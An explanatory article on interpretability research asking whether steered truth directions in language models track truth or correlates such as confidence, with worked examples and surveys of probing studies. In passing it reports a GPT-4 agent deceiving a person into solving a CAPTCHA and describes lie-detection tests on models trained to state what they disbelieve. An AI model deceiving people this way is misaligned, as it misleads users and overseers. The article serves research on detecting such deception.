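# Is a steered truthfulness direction really truthfulness, or something correlated with it?

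## What is a truthfulness direction, and how is it found and steered?

A large language model is a program that computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. A chatbot writes its answer by repeatedly picking a next piece according to these probabilities. To compute them, the model first computes many intermediate numbers, all of which researchers can read. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is an advantage over studying brains. Since 2022, several groups have reported that a weighted sum of these intermediate numbers tends to be high when the model processes a true statement and low when it processes a false one. The weights form a truthfulness direction, which many papers call a truth direction.

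A model sometimes outputs a falsehood because it lacks better information, and sometimes despite having it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) recounts a case from OpenAI in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming poor eyesight, after writing in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot. If a direction in a model's activations represented truth, reading it would help an operator catch cases like this, and steering along it might make the model more truthful. But the direction may instead represent something that usually accompanies truth.

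### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. It then passes the lists through a stack of layers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the work of one layer as

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + fˡ

Here hˡ is the list for one token after layer l. The term aˡ comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens, and fˡ comes from a small network that works on each token separately. Each layer adds to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a probability for every token in its vocabulary (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

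An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026). A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers, and a researcher has to choose which layers and tokens to examine.

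Most studies look at the final token. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so only the final token's activation can draw on the whole sentence. To check this choice, Marks and Tegmark saved a model's activations on a true statement ("The city of Toronto is in Canada"), then ran the model again with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto". They pasted in one saved activation at a time and recorded how far the model's output shifted from FALSE towards TRUE. One group of influential activations was at the end of the statement, over the last word and the full stop. They chose the full stop because activations over the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, with every sentence about China together whether true or false.

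### A property as a direction

An activation can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and a direction as an arrow in that space. Each is a list of 4,096 numbers. The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, which gives the point's position along the arrow.

d · h = d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + … + dₙhₙ

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store properties as directions, so that an activation's position along a direction corresponds to the amount of some property. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each activation as lying more or less far along thousands of such directions at once. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

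As a toy example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, and a model stores truth along the direction (1, 0) and formality of wording along (1, 1). These directions are not at right angles, and in real models they often won't be either. Truth is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, formality is 3, 0 or −3, and each activation is the sum of the two contributions. A formal true statement then has the activation 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (4, 3).

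| Statement | Label | Formality | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 3 | (4, 3) | 8 | 1 |
| B | true | 0 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| C | true | −3 | (−2, −3) | −4 | 1 |
| D | false | 3 | (2, 3) | 4 | −1 |
| E | false | 0 | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| F | false | −3 | (−4, −3) | −8 | −1 |

A researcher has only the labels and the activations, and must estimate the direction from them. The two score columns give the scores for the directions that two standard methods produce.

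### Ways of finding a direction

The simplest method takes the average activation of the true statements, μ₊, and the average of the false ones, μ₋, and subtracts:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

In the toy case the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so d = (2, 0), which points exactly along truth. The method needs no training. Marks and Tegmark call it mass-mean probing, and others call it difference of means. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that when the examples come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share.

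Logistic regression instead searches for the weights that best predict the labels. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the overall average from every activation, and then fit

p(true) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ converts any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until true examples get probabilities near 1 and false ones near 0, and the trained w is used as the direction. A simple classifier like this that takes activations as input is called a probe. Researchers also use the word for difference-of-means scores.

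Marks and Tegmark explain why the two methods can disagree even on clean data. Along (2, 0), the formal falsehood D scores 4 and the informal truth C scores −4, because formality also affects the score. Logistic regression gives (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the formality direction, so formality has no effect and every truth scores 1 and every falsehood −1. But (1, −1) is 45 degrees away from the direction in which this model stores truth, which matters a good deal for steering, even though it classifies the statements better.

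Marks and Tegmark also use a third method, which scores activations with Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ describes how the entries of the activations vary together within each class. This is linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. For bell-shaped data with the same spread in both classes, it gives the same direction as logistic regression. The options have changed little since Marks and Tegmark's work. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) chose among the same three methods for their probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*.

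Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, went after honesty, and did it with instructions. Their recipe runs as follows.

1. Take a true statement, and put it in a chat model's mouth twice. Before one copy, the user tells the model to "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world". Before the other copy the word is "dishonest".
2. Cut the statement off after each token in turn, and record the activation at the cut under both instructions.
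3. Subtract one activation from the other, and scale the difference to a standard length.
4. Flip the sign of every other difference.
5. Take the first principal component of the whole set, the single arrow along which the differences spread out most.

If the differences are Dᵢ, the result is the unit vector v that maximizes the sum of (v · Dᵢ)². The signs are flipped because principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average, and if all the differences pointed the same way, that step would remove what they have in common. The sign of v is arbitrary, so labels are used to decide which direction means honest. Zou and colleagues report that 5 to 128 pairs are typically enough.

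In their version for truthfulness, the prompt contains a question and an answer and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", and they read the activation at the last token. They warn that with few examples the main component may pick up some superficial feature of the sample. This risk is built into the method, which returns the largest source of variation, whatever that is.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without truth labels altogether. They took yes-or-no questions and wrote each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One member of each pair must be true and the other false. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions, so that the answer word itself would not give the game away. Then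 they searched for a probe whose probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ for the two versions make this loss small, on average over all pairs:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is small when the two probabilities add up to about one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term penalizes assigning 0.5 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Swapping the first pair to 0.2 and 0.9 also gives 0.05, so the loss alone doesn't determine which end of the direction means true.

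Truth satisfies these constraints, but so does any other property that holds of exactly one member of each pair, such as being the answer most people would give. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, argued that few features other than truth would satisfy them.

### How well a probe reads

Researchers mostly compare probes using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn true statement scores higher than a randomly drawn false one. The toy table has nine pairs of one true and one false statement. Along (2, 0), A's score of 8 is higher than the scores of all three false statements, B's 2 is higher than those of E and F, and C's −4 is higher than only F's. The true statement scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Along (1, −1), the true statement scores higher in all nine pairs, so the AUROC is 1.

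Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A value of 0 means the probe has the order exactly backwards, which takes as much information as getting it right. Reversing the arrow (1, −1) lowers the toy AUROC from 1 to 0. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the AUROC, because only the order counts. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy because accuracy depends on a cut-off between "true" and "false", and no single cut-off suits both methods or carries over between datasets.

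### Steering

Reading leaves the model alone. Steering changes an activation while the model is running, and lets the later layers carry on from the changed value:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computed d from two contrasting prompts by subtracting one prompt's activation at one layer from the other's. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) gives the form now in common use, where d is the average difference in activations over a set of contrasting pairs.

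In the toy case, adding the difference of means once to the falsehood E at (−1, 0) gives (1, 0), the position of the truth B. Adding the logistic regression arrow (1, −1) instead gives (0, −1), and the probe's score goes from −1 (false) to 1 (true). But (0, −1) is where this model would store a truth with a formality of −1, so the push also changed formality. The probe's score doesn't reflect that change because, by construction, it doesn't depend on formality. If the model's output then changed, either property could be responsible.

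The steering strength α is meaningful only relative to a unit, and papers use different units. Marks and Tegmark scale the direction vector so that, as measured by the probe, adding it once moves the average false statement to the average true one. Bajwa and Poesio do the same and try strengths from −2 to 2. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, measure α in standard deviations of the activations along the direction. They also steer a different part of the model, the attention heads, which are the parallel units that make up attention in each layer. They fit one probe per head, rank the heads by how well their probes do on held-out examples, and steer only the best ones, at every token the model writes. They say the right strength has to be found by trial and error.

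Researchers can also delete a direction from a model's activations. Zou and colleagues do this by subtracting each activation's component along v. If v is (1, 0), for example, the activation (4, 3) becomes (0, 3). If the model then does worse at a task, that is some evidence that it was using the deleted component.

### Truth, correctness, belief and honesty

Papers on this subject use "truthful", "correct" and "honest" loosely. Poulis and colleagues use "truthfulness" and "correctness" interchangeably and say so in a footnote. These words mean different things, and a probe could track one of them without the others.

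A statement's truth depends on the world, while an answer's correctness depends on an answer key. Marks and Tegmark do not count "What country is Paris in? France" as having a truth value, although the answer is right. An answer can also be correct without asserting anything about the world. In TruthfulQA, the set of 817 questions about common misconceptions that Li and colleagues used, the reference answer to one question is "I have no comment."

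Belief and honesty bring in the speaker. *Truthful AI* (2021) sets out the relations in three formulas, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.

Together, the formulas imply that a system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but a truthful system need not be both. A system that states nothing is trivially truthful and honest, which is why the usual TruthfulQA score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness.

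Whether language models believe anything is disputed, so Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a working definition in *The MASK Benchmark*: a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to lie. They ask the same neutral question three times, add indirect questions for yes-or-no matters, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. "Default belief" is a good name for a belief found this way. They define lying as stating something other than the belief with the intent that the listener accept it.

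Suppose a model consistently says, when asked neutrally, that the capital of Australia is Sydney. That answer is honest but false. A user then offers the model a reward for misleading a rival in a quiz, and it tells the rival "Canberra". The model has lied, even though its statement is true. A probe for truth should score the second answer higher, while a probe for honesty should score the first higher. On a dataset where the model's beliefs are all accurate and it never lies, the two probes would give the same results.

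*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition of honesty further. It requires self-knowledge as well as faithful expression, so an honest model must also recognise what it doesn't know.

The methods start from quite different contrasts. Marks and Tegmark sort statements by truth. Li, Patel and colleagues sort answers by an answer key. Burns and colleagues included questions such as whether a film review is positive, where "true" means that the answer fits the review. The honesty recipe stands out because both copies of every statement are true. Bajwa and Poesio use a close relative of it for deception. They take 306 true facts, cut each one off five words before the end, and place it after a description of the assistant as honest or as deceptive. In such data, only the instruction and whatever the model does because of it vary.

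### What the labels leave open

A direction that separates true statements from false ones may still track something other than truth. "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is in Egypt" is false, but the first is also a more likely string of words, a more familiar pairing of names, and what most people believe. Marks and Tegmark say that their simple statements cannot separate "true" from "uncontroversial" or "widely believed". A rival property is any other property that correlates with truth in the training data.

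The arithmetic shows what a rival does. Suppose an activation contains an amount t of truth along one arrow and an amount r of the rival along another, and that everything else averages out. The difference of means is then

μ₊ − μ₋ = Δt × (truth arrow) + Δr × (rival arrow)

where Δt and Δr are the gaps between the two classes in average truth and average rival. In the toy table the true and false statements were equally formal on average, so Δr was zero and the method found truth exactly. Had the true statements been two points more formal on average, the answer would have been 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (4, 2), a blend, and anyone steering with it would push on both at once.

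Logistic regression can cancel out a rival feature if the training examples include enough cases where that feature varies independently of truth. If the two always vary together, no fitting method can separate them. Every formula above would return exactly the same vector if the classes were renamed "likely" and "unlikely", or "widely believed" and "not widely believed", with the same examples in each.

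A high AUROC on examples of the same kind does not show which property the probe found, because a property that correlates with the labels could also separate the examples. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark raised the worry that earlier probes might be picking up "other features that correlate with truth", and Bajwa and Poesio were still designing their tests around it in October 2026. "Truthfulness direction" is therefore a hypothesis about a vector, and testing it requires examples where those other features don't correlate with truth.

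## What would show that a direction measures truthfulness and not a correlate?

Psychologists face the same problem when they measure something like anxiety. They can't observe it directly, so they write a test and then have to argue that its scores measure anxiety and not something correlated with it. In the 1950s, they worked out what such an argument needs, and most of it applies to directions in activations.

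### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the standard account of construct validation in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct is an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that researchers postulate and expect to affect test scores. Construct validation means showing that a test measures a construct when no existing measure fully captures it.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means no linear relation.) That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, more evidence is needed, because X might measure academic ambition instead. So Cronbach and Meehl imagine more findings. X correlates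 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly the student thinks under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, all of which support the anxiety interpretation. X hardly correlates with social class or vocational aim, which counts against the ambition interpretation because a measure of ambition should correlate with both.

A truth probe's high AUROC on data like its training data shows that the probe predicts the labels. It doesn't show that the probe measures truthfulness, because a correlate of truthfulness could predict the same labels.

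A perfect match with the labels can also be a bad sign. Cronbach and Meehl say that an intelligence test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because intelligence and age are different things. By the same reasoning, a probe for what a model believes should disagree with the labels wherever the model is mistaken.

They also describe how a measure can come to deserve more trust than the labels it was based on. People first valued thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. They came to trust thermometers over touch after the readings turned out to be more regular, with samples of one material melting at nearly the same reading, and physicists found a theory that explained why mercury expands. People who want to use truth probes on questions that nobody can answer hope to trust the probes in a similar way, but trust in thermometers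 rested on much more than agreement with touch.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these ideas into a procedure. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with measures of the same trait that use different methods. It has discriminant validity if its scores don't correlate too strongly with measures of other traits. They point out that every score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method. For example, two questionnaires may correlate only because some people tick "yes" to everything.

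Their remedy is to measure several traits by several methods, and to put the correlation of every score with every other in one table. They look for four things:

1. Two measures of the same trait by different methods correlate clearly above zero.
2. That correlation is higher than either measure's correlation with a different trait measured by the other method.
3. It is also higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
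4. The same traits go together whichever methods are used.

Only the first is about convergence, and published tests often failed the others. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated each other's honesty and also took a word-association test meant to measure it. The honesty ratings correlated 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but only 0.12 with the word-association test. Presumably the children gave high ratings on everything to classmates they liked.

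The next table applies the matrix to a truth probe. **All the numbers are invented.** The traits are truth, the model's confidence and its obedience to instructions. Each trait is measured by two methods, a probe on the activations and an assessment of the output. For the output method, a fact-checker marks each answer, the model's probability for the answer gives its confidence, and a rater judges whether the model followed the instructions. Each value in brackets is a measure's correlation with a repeat of itself.

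| | Truth (probe) | Confidence (probe) | Obedience (probe) | Truth (output) | Confidence (output) | Obedience (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (probe) | (0.92) | | | | | |
| Confidence (probe) | 0.81 | (0.91) | | | | |
| Obedience (probe) | 0.23 | 0.23 | (0.88) | | | |
| Truth (output) | **0.54** | 0.54 | 0.17 | (0.95) | | |
| Confidence (output) | 0.72 | **0.72** | 0.20 | 0.48 | (0.90) | |
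| Obedience (output) | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.64** | 0.15 | 0.18 | (0.85) |

The bold values compare two measures of one trait, and all are well above zero. A researcher who computed only the 0.54 would correctly report that the truth probe predicts the fact-checker's marks, but would miss that the confidence probe predicts them exactly as well. The truth probe also correlates 0.72 with the model's confidence in its answer, so both probes are measuring confidence. The truth probe barely correlates with obedience, so obedience is not the explanation.

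*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of analysis to language models' answers rather than their activations. The researchers gave 18 models two personality questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, and required the correlations between matching traits to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. The invented truth probe's correlation with the other measure of truthfulness is 0.34 higher than its correlation with obedience but 0.18 lower than its correlation with confidence. Its average margin is therefore 0.08, below the 0.40 threshold.

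### A confidence reader that passes for a truth probe

A direction that tracks only a model's confidence can still label most of its answers correctly as true or false. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It is confident on 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Labeling the confident answers true and the rest false would correctly label 720 right answers and 140 wrong ones, or 86% of the total.

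| | Confident | Not confident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Suppose a probe measures only confidence and labels an answer "true" when the model is confident. It is right on 720 + 140 = 860 answers, or 86%. If we pair each correct answer with each wrong one, the correct answer scores higher in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of pairs, and the two tie in 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34%. A tie counts half, so the AUROC is 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80, which many people would consider decent for a truth probe.

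In the other 140 cases, confidence and correctness conflict, with 80 correct answers given low confidence and 60 wrong answers given high confidence. The probe misclassifies all of them, so its AUROC on them is 0. A probe that measured correctness but made random errors 14% of the time would have the same overall accuracy of 86%, but it would classify about 120 of the 140 correctly.

Real directions may well be blends, and then conflict cases need more care. Let t be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, let c be 1 or −1 for confident or not, and suppose the score is

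score = a × t + b × c

In every conflict case c = −t, so the score is (a − b) × t. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the probe classifies every conflict case correctly, even though confidence contributes almost as much to the score as truth does. Conflict cases alone show only which contribution is larger. To find b, a researcher has to compare equally correct answers that differ in confidence, whose scores differ by 2b. This comparison requires examples from all four cells of the table.

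High scores on the 60 confident mistakes count against the claim that a probe reads truth, but not against the claim that it reads belief. If the model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, a perfect probe for belief would give "Sydney" a high score, just as the confidence reader does. Anyone running the test therefore has to say beforehand whether the direction is supposed to represent truth or belief.

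### Transfer as convergent evidence

The obvious convergent test for a direction in activations is whether a probe transfers to different kinds of statements. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one scale, with reliability as agreement between very similar measurements and validity as agreement between very different ones. If a probe is fitted on statements about cities, testing it on other statements about cities is closer to measuring reliability. Testing it on arithmetic, or on a model's own answers in conversation, is closer to measuring validity.

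Successful transfer to new data rules out correlates that exist only in the training data, such as a quirk of city names, but not correlates that are also present in the new data. For example, a direction that measures the model's confidence would transfer well from geography to chemistry if the model tended to be confident when right in both.

A failed transfer is also ambiguous. Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two measures of a trait disagree: neither measures it, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing. So the probe may have found a property other than truth, or the model may represent truth differently in different domains.

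Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that truth is especially hard to separate from its correlates because researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with certainty. An image classifier that has only seen cows on grass may mistake a cow on sand for a camel, but researchers can photograph more cows on sand. For truth probes, the need for certain labels rules out statements like "We are morally responsible for our choices" and most of economics. Among the settled facts that remain, truth nearly coincides with other properties, such as being "true and commonly believed", "true and verifiable", or accepted by scientists.

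This problem is worse for some properties than for others. Researchers can test for common belief with misconceptions that the public still holds but experts have settled. Testing for "true and verifiable" is much harder, because it differs from truth only on true statements that nobody can verify, so nobody could label the test examples. People would most like to use a truth probe on questions that nobody can check. Models may have no reason to represent a property as contrived as "true and verifiable", but that is an argument about what models are likely to learn, and no test set can settle it.

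### Conflict cases as discriminant evidence

Conflict cases test only one named rival explanation at a time. Campbell and Fiske say that researchers can't show that a measure differs from all other traits, only that it overlaps little with the ones in the study, so the choice of rivals matters. In their example, social poise would be easy to tell apart from an interest in art, but researchers should also compare it with leadership. For a truth probe, sentence length is easy to tell apart from truth, but likelihood and confidence are hard.

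*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tests lie detectors on conflict cases, using 13 "model organisms", models trained to have a particular flaw so that researchers can study it. These models state one thing while their written reasoning reveals that they believe the opposite. Cooney compared four detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a judge that reads the model's reasoning. When 31 ordinary models lied because a prompt gave them a motive, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On the model organisms, both probes and the probability classifier performed much worse. The judge still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracies on lies and on honest statements). But Cooney had confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the models' reasoning and acknowledges that this favours a detector that does the same, which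 is another instance of the shared-method problem.

A probe can also fail on conflict cases because they are unusual. Correct answers that a model is unsure of tend to come from hard questions, and a probe trained on easy questions may do badly on them whatever property it measures. This could explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one near 0, which means the probe consistently ranks false answers above true ones. In that case, it is probably measuring the rival property.

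### Steering as a test of use

A probe can extract information that the model never uses in that form. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but he doesn't believe them, and he acts on his own forecasts when he buys shares.

Steering can show whether the model uses the direction. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes what a good test might look like. A model is asked what to bring out in the rain and chooses an umbrella over a newspaper. The experimenter then pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model had been relying on that direction as a belief, it should now give worse advice, and perhaps recommend the newspaper. This test is more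 demanding than checking whether a push makes the model output "FALSE" instead of "TRUE", because the direction has to affect a decision that depends on the fact.

Even if steering along a direction changes a model's answers, the effect could come from a correlate of truthfulness, such as confidence, since raising a model's confidence might also change its answers. Steering towards truth should lead the model to stop making a confident mistake, while steering towards confidence should make it repeat the mistake more firmly.

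A null result is also hard to interpret. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, so steering could change a model's beliefs without making its output more truthful.

### Control tasks

All of this assumes that the probe found something in the activations rather than memorising its training examples. A probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels on a few thousand examples. Hewitt and Liang introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In their work on grammar, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on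 this control task.

To check a truth probe, a researcher could give every city a random label and train a second probe to predict that label from statements that mention the city. If the second probe did nearly as well as the truth probe, the truth probe's high accuracy would be weak evidence of anything. If the truth probe did much better, that would show it relies on some regularity in the activations, but the regularity could be confidence or likelihood rather than truth.

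### Why consistency is not enough

The limits on labelling don't apply to Burns and colleagues' consistency search, which only requires that the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question add up to one and stay away from 0.5. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this requirement doesn't single out truth or any other feature.

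The proof takes two lines. Pick any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if not. Now take the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss on every question is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0 = 0

A probe that perfectly detects even letter counts and one that perfectly detects truth would both score zero, the best possible score on this measure.

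A second theorem covers real probes, which output probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Any trained probe can be changed to classify every question by any other property without changing its loss. The change is to replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on each question where the probe and the property disagree. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for a corrected loss, because the original one favours values near 0 over values near 1. The corrected second term is min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)². For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. After the replacement they are 0.1 and 0.8, and the loss is still 0.02.

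The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them. A linear probe can't express every property of a large set of questions, and which one it learns depends on what is prominent in the activations. Truth might be the most prominent, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They asked it whether film reviews were positive, and randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. In many training runs that differed only in their random starting weights, the probe trained by consistency search distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

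In a more natural version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again assigned at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may have been detecting only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking an opinion. Logistic regression trained on the correct labels still predicted the reviews' sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information.

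Levinstein and Herrmann found the same weakness without planting anything in the data. They ran consistency search on Meta's LLaMA 30B, pairing factual sentences with their negations. At one layer, the probe gave the plain sentences an average score of 0.99 and the negated ones 0.01, but its accuracy was 57%. It had mostly learned to detect the word "not", even though they had subtracted each group's average activation to remove that signal.

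Requiring a direction to obey more rules of logic would exclude directions that track letter counts or stray words, but not those that track a coherent person's beliefs, which obey the same rules as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent many such sets of beliefs, since knowing what a political group or a famous person thinks helps predict text.

### The argument from Tarski

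In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) argues that no probe can match truth, however good the data. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can fully define truth for its own sentences. A probe will misclassify the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE" whichever answer it gives, because the sentence is true if the probe outputs FALSE and false if it outputs TRUE.

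Letting the probe output degrees of truth between 0 and 1 helps only a little. "This sentence is not true" can then get 0.5 without contradiction, but Jansma recreates the contradiction with "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5".

The reasoning is sound, but it applies to any probe, linear or not, so the title's mention of directions is a bit misleading. The result is also less of a paradox than it looks. A trained probe's output for the sentence is fixed, and the sentence is simply true or false, so a probe that always answers TRUE or FALSE will make at least one mistake.

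That mistake concerns a sentence about the probe's own score. Probes for truth, likelihood and confidence would all fail on Jansma's sentence, so the failure doesn't show which of these a probe measures when the sentence is "Paris is in France". Jansma also trained a small probe on Qwen3.5-4B. It classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly and gave scattered scores to the self-defeating sentences. Those sentences are unlike anything in its 120 training examples, so scattered scores would be unsurprising even without Tarski's theorem.

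The argument does not apply to a probe for belief. If the model disbelieves the sentence and the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true and the model is mistaken, but the probe's output still matches the model's belief.

### Proposed standards

Two groups have listed requirements that a direction should meet. Herrmann and Levinstein give four for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They treat each as a matter of degree and argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Their accuracy requirement covers only matters the model ought to get right, much as someone learning an unknown language from its speakers starts with remarks about the rain rather than monetary policy.

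In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) list five criteria for truth probes: correlation, generalization, selectivity, manipulation and locality. They use "selectivity" to mean that a probe should abstain on statements that are neither true nor false as far as the model could know, and they tested this with invented places, medicines and words. Hewitt and Liang use the term differently. The table combines the lists and gives, for each test, something other than truth that could pass it.

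| Criterion | Test | What else could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Herrmann and Levinstein); correlation (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad) | The probe separates true from false on new examples of the same kind | Wording that goes with truth in that dataset |
| Coherence (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Scores survive rephrasing, reverse under negation and fit together across "and" and "or" | The beliefs of any coherent character |
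| Uniformity (Herrmann and Levinstein); generalization (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad) | The same probe works in other domains | Confidence |
| Selectivity (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad) | The probe abstains where the model has nothing to go on | Recall of a matching fact |
| Use (Herrmann and Levinstein); manipulation (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad) | Pushing along the direction changes the output as predicted | Anything else that affects the answer |
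| Locality (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad) | The push affects relevant words and leaves unrelated ones alone | Likelihood |

A direction that measures only a correlate of truthfulness can pass the locality test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut a statement off before its last part ("The city of Riga is in"), push the activation along the direction and then against it, and measure how much more the probability of the correct ending changes than that of a random ending of the same length. This rules out a push that disturbs all words equally. But "Latvia" is also the likely ending, so a direction for likelihood would produce the same result. The comparison with random endings is therefore not enough to support their conclusion that a direction which passes belongs to a mechanism for truth "without being confused with other concepts".

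In their experiments, steering along a direction from an earlier method had nearly as large an effect on this measure as steering along their own direction (0.41 against 0.44), even though the earlier method's probe did poorly on new datasets. Success at steering therefore can't replace the other tests.

A direction that met all the criteria would be a much stronger candidate than one with only a high AUROC. But on test data without misconceptions, a direction for what most people believe could meet them all. Neither list separately requires the probe to score correctly when truth and a named rival disagree. Without that requirement, a direction can pass every other test and still measure the rival.

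## Does a truth probe work on new topics, sentence forms and tasks?

Researchers have tested truth probes on data increasingly unlike the training examples: other topics, different sentence structures, sentences that take several steps to check, and answers to questions. Probes trained on simple facts transfer well to other simple facts. Results on data less like the training examples are mixed, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

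### Other topics

Marks and Tegmark built small datasets, each with one topic and one sentence template, so that they could train a probe on one and test it on another. One dataset has statements about which country a city is in, another has translations of 354 Spanish words, and a third has 1,980 comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They used Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

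In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with each of three fitting methods. The two datasets share almost no words or knowledge, so a probe that had learned only some quirk of number words would have had no basis for classifying the translations.

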